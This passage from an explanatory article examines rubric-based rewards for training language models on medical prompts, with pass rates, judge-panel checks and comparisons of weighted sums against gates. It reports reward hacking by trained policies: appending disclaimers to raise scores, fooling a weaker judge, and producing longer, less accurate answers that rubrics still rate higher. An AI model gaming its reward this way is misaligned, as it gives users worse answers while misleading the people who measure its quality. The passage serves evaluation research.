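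A stable ranking can still be wrong. If a criterion should be a gate, no weight between half and one and a half times the written one will make it act as one. The method also compares only existing answers, and training with different weights would produce different ones. A developer can test for a missing gate by varying the formula along with the weights.

### Critical failures beside the mean

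The simplest way to fix the problem with Policies S and T is to report the rate of critical failures next to the mean reward, as Dent does for *HealthCraft*. He also ran every task three times and counted how often a model met all criteria in at least one run and how often it did so in all three.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs that met all criteria | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Tasks with at least one such run | 37.9% | 24.6% |
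| Tasks with three such runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |

The average over prompts hides that Claude's successes are concentrated on certain tasks. If every task were equally hard for Claude and the runs were independent, it would complete only 1.5% of tasks three times in a row. The actual figure is nine times as high, yet on 62% of tasks Claude never met all criteria.

Measuring rare failures requires large samples. If a model makes no critical mistakes in 300 independent answers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers with no critical mistakes. A worst-case result also depends on the number of attempts. With a failure rate of 2%, at least one of 16 answers will fail 28% of the time, so a report should state how many answers each worst-case result covers. These figures count only failures that someone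 has classified as critical and that the judge detects.

### Pass rates during training

Pass rates for individual criteria show where a rising reward comes from. Prompt-specific rubrics share few criteria, so a developer has to group the criteria by kind and track each kind's pass rate on a fixed set of prompts. Dent assigns every criterion to one of six dimensions, which it uses for this diagnosis but not in the reward.

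In an example from training, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. The table breaks down the overall pass rates mentioned earlier.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
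| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The pass rate rose most for criteria about disclaimers, which a model can append to almost any answer. It fell only for criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules for a treatment. Even splitting the score into two broad categories would partly hide this decline, which shrinks from six points to two when these criteria are grouped with the correctness criteria.

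A pass rate can also rise because the policy has learned to fool the judge. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In a third of all such errors, the criterion required two things and the judge marked it as met when the response satisfied only one. Merging a dose and its unit into one criterion therefore prevents partial credit only if the judge checks both.

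Comparisons across prompts can also mislead. When the researchers pooled all prompts, answers with higher rubric scores did not seem to contain more incorrect claims, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, rubric scores and incorrect claims were positively correlated (0.18).

### Judges without the rubric

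All these checks start from the rubric's criteria, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts with and without the rubric. In the comparison without it, the judges saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 304, and did the opposite on only eight.

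| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The instructions for the rubric-free judges probably exaggerated the reversal, because the judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Still, a preference for short answers does not easily explain the lower ratings for correctness and relevance.

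The effect was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on faults. Among the 718 prompts without ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when it judged without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Each configuration was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Missing criteria or the wrong formula?

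Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to failures that the rubrics leave unspecified, such as bloated or subtly false content. Alternatively, the rubric scores may have reflected the decline, but gains elsewhere made up for it in the summed reward.

The changes in the pass rates, +14.9 points for presence-based criteria and −2.0 for absence-based ones, allow a rough test. If absence-based criteria had a share $a$ of the weight, the trained model would score lower only if

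$$14.9\,(1-a) < 2.0\,a \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > 0.88$$

Their actual share is about 9%, and hardly any developer would raise it to 88%. The existing criteria thus captured little of the decline that the rubric-free judges found, which supports the explanation that criteria were missing. But the calculation covers only weighted sums of two broad categories, and a policy trained with other weights would have written different answers.

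Rescoring the same answers with other formulas would be a better test, and it needs no new training. If the untrained model scored higher on most prompts under a gate on the existing absence-based criteria, the verdicts would already contain evidence of the problem and the sum would be hiding it. If the trained model scored higher under every reasonable formula, the rubric would lack the necessary criteria.

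The most direct evidence would come from four training runs that combine the original or an expanded rubric with a sum or a stricter rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to this design, with holistic judgment as the alternative to the sum. The table rearranges the appropriateness scores from the previous section for Qwen3-4B, which had 54.1 before training:

| | Original criteria | With a criterion for focus and scope |
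|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic judgment | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The new criterion adds 7 to 8 points under either method, and holistic judgment adds 10 to 11 with either rubric. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for these medical rubrics. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a holistic judge can also penalize faults that the rubric omits. A program that applied a gate to separate verdicts would better isolate the formula's effect.

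Even the best combination remains ten points below the untrained model. Appropriateness itself covers only the things physicians thought to check. None of these checks will reveal an outdated dose that the rubric doesn't mention and every judge believes is correct.
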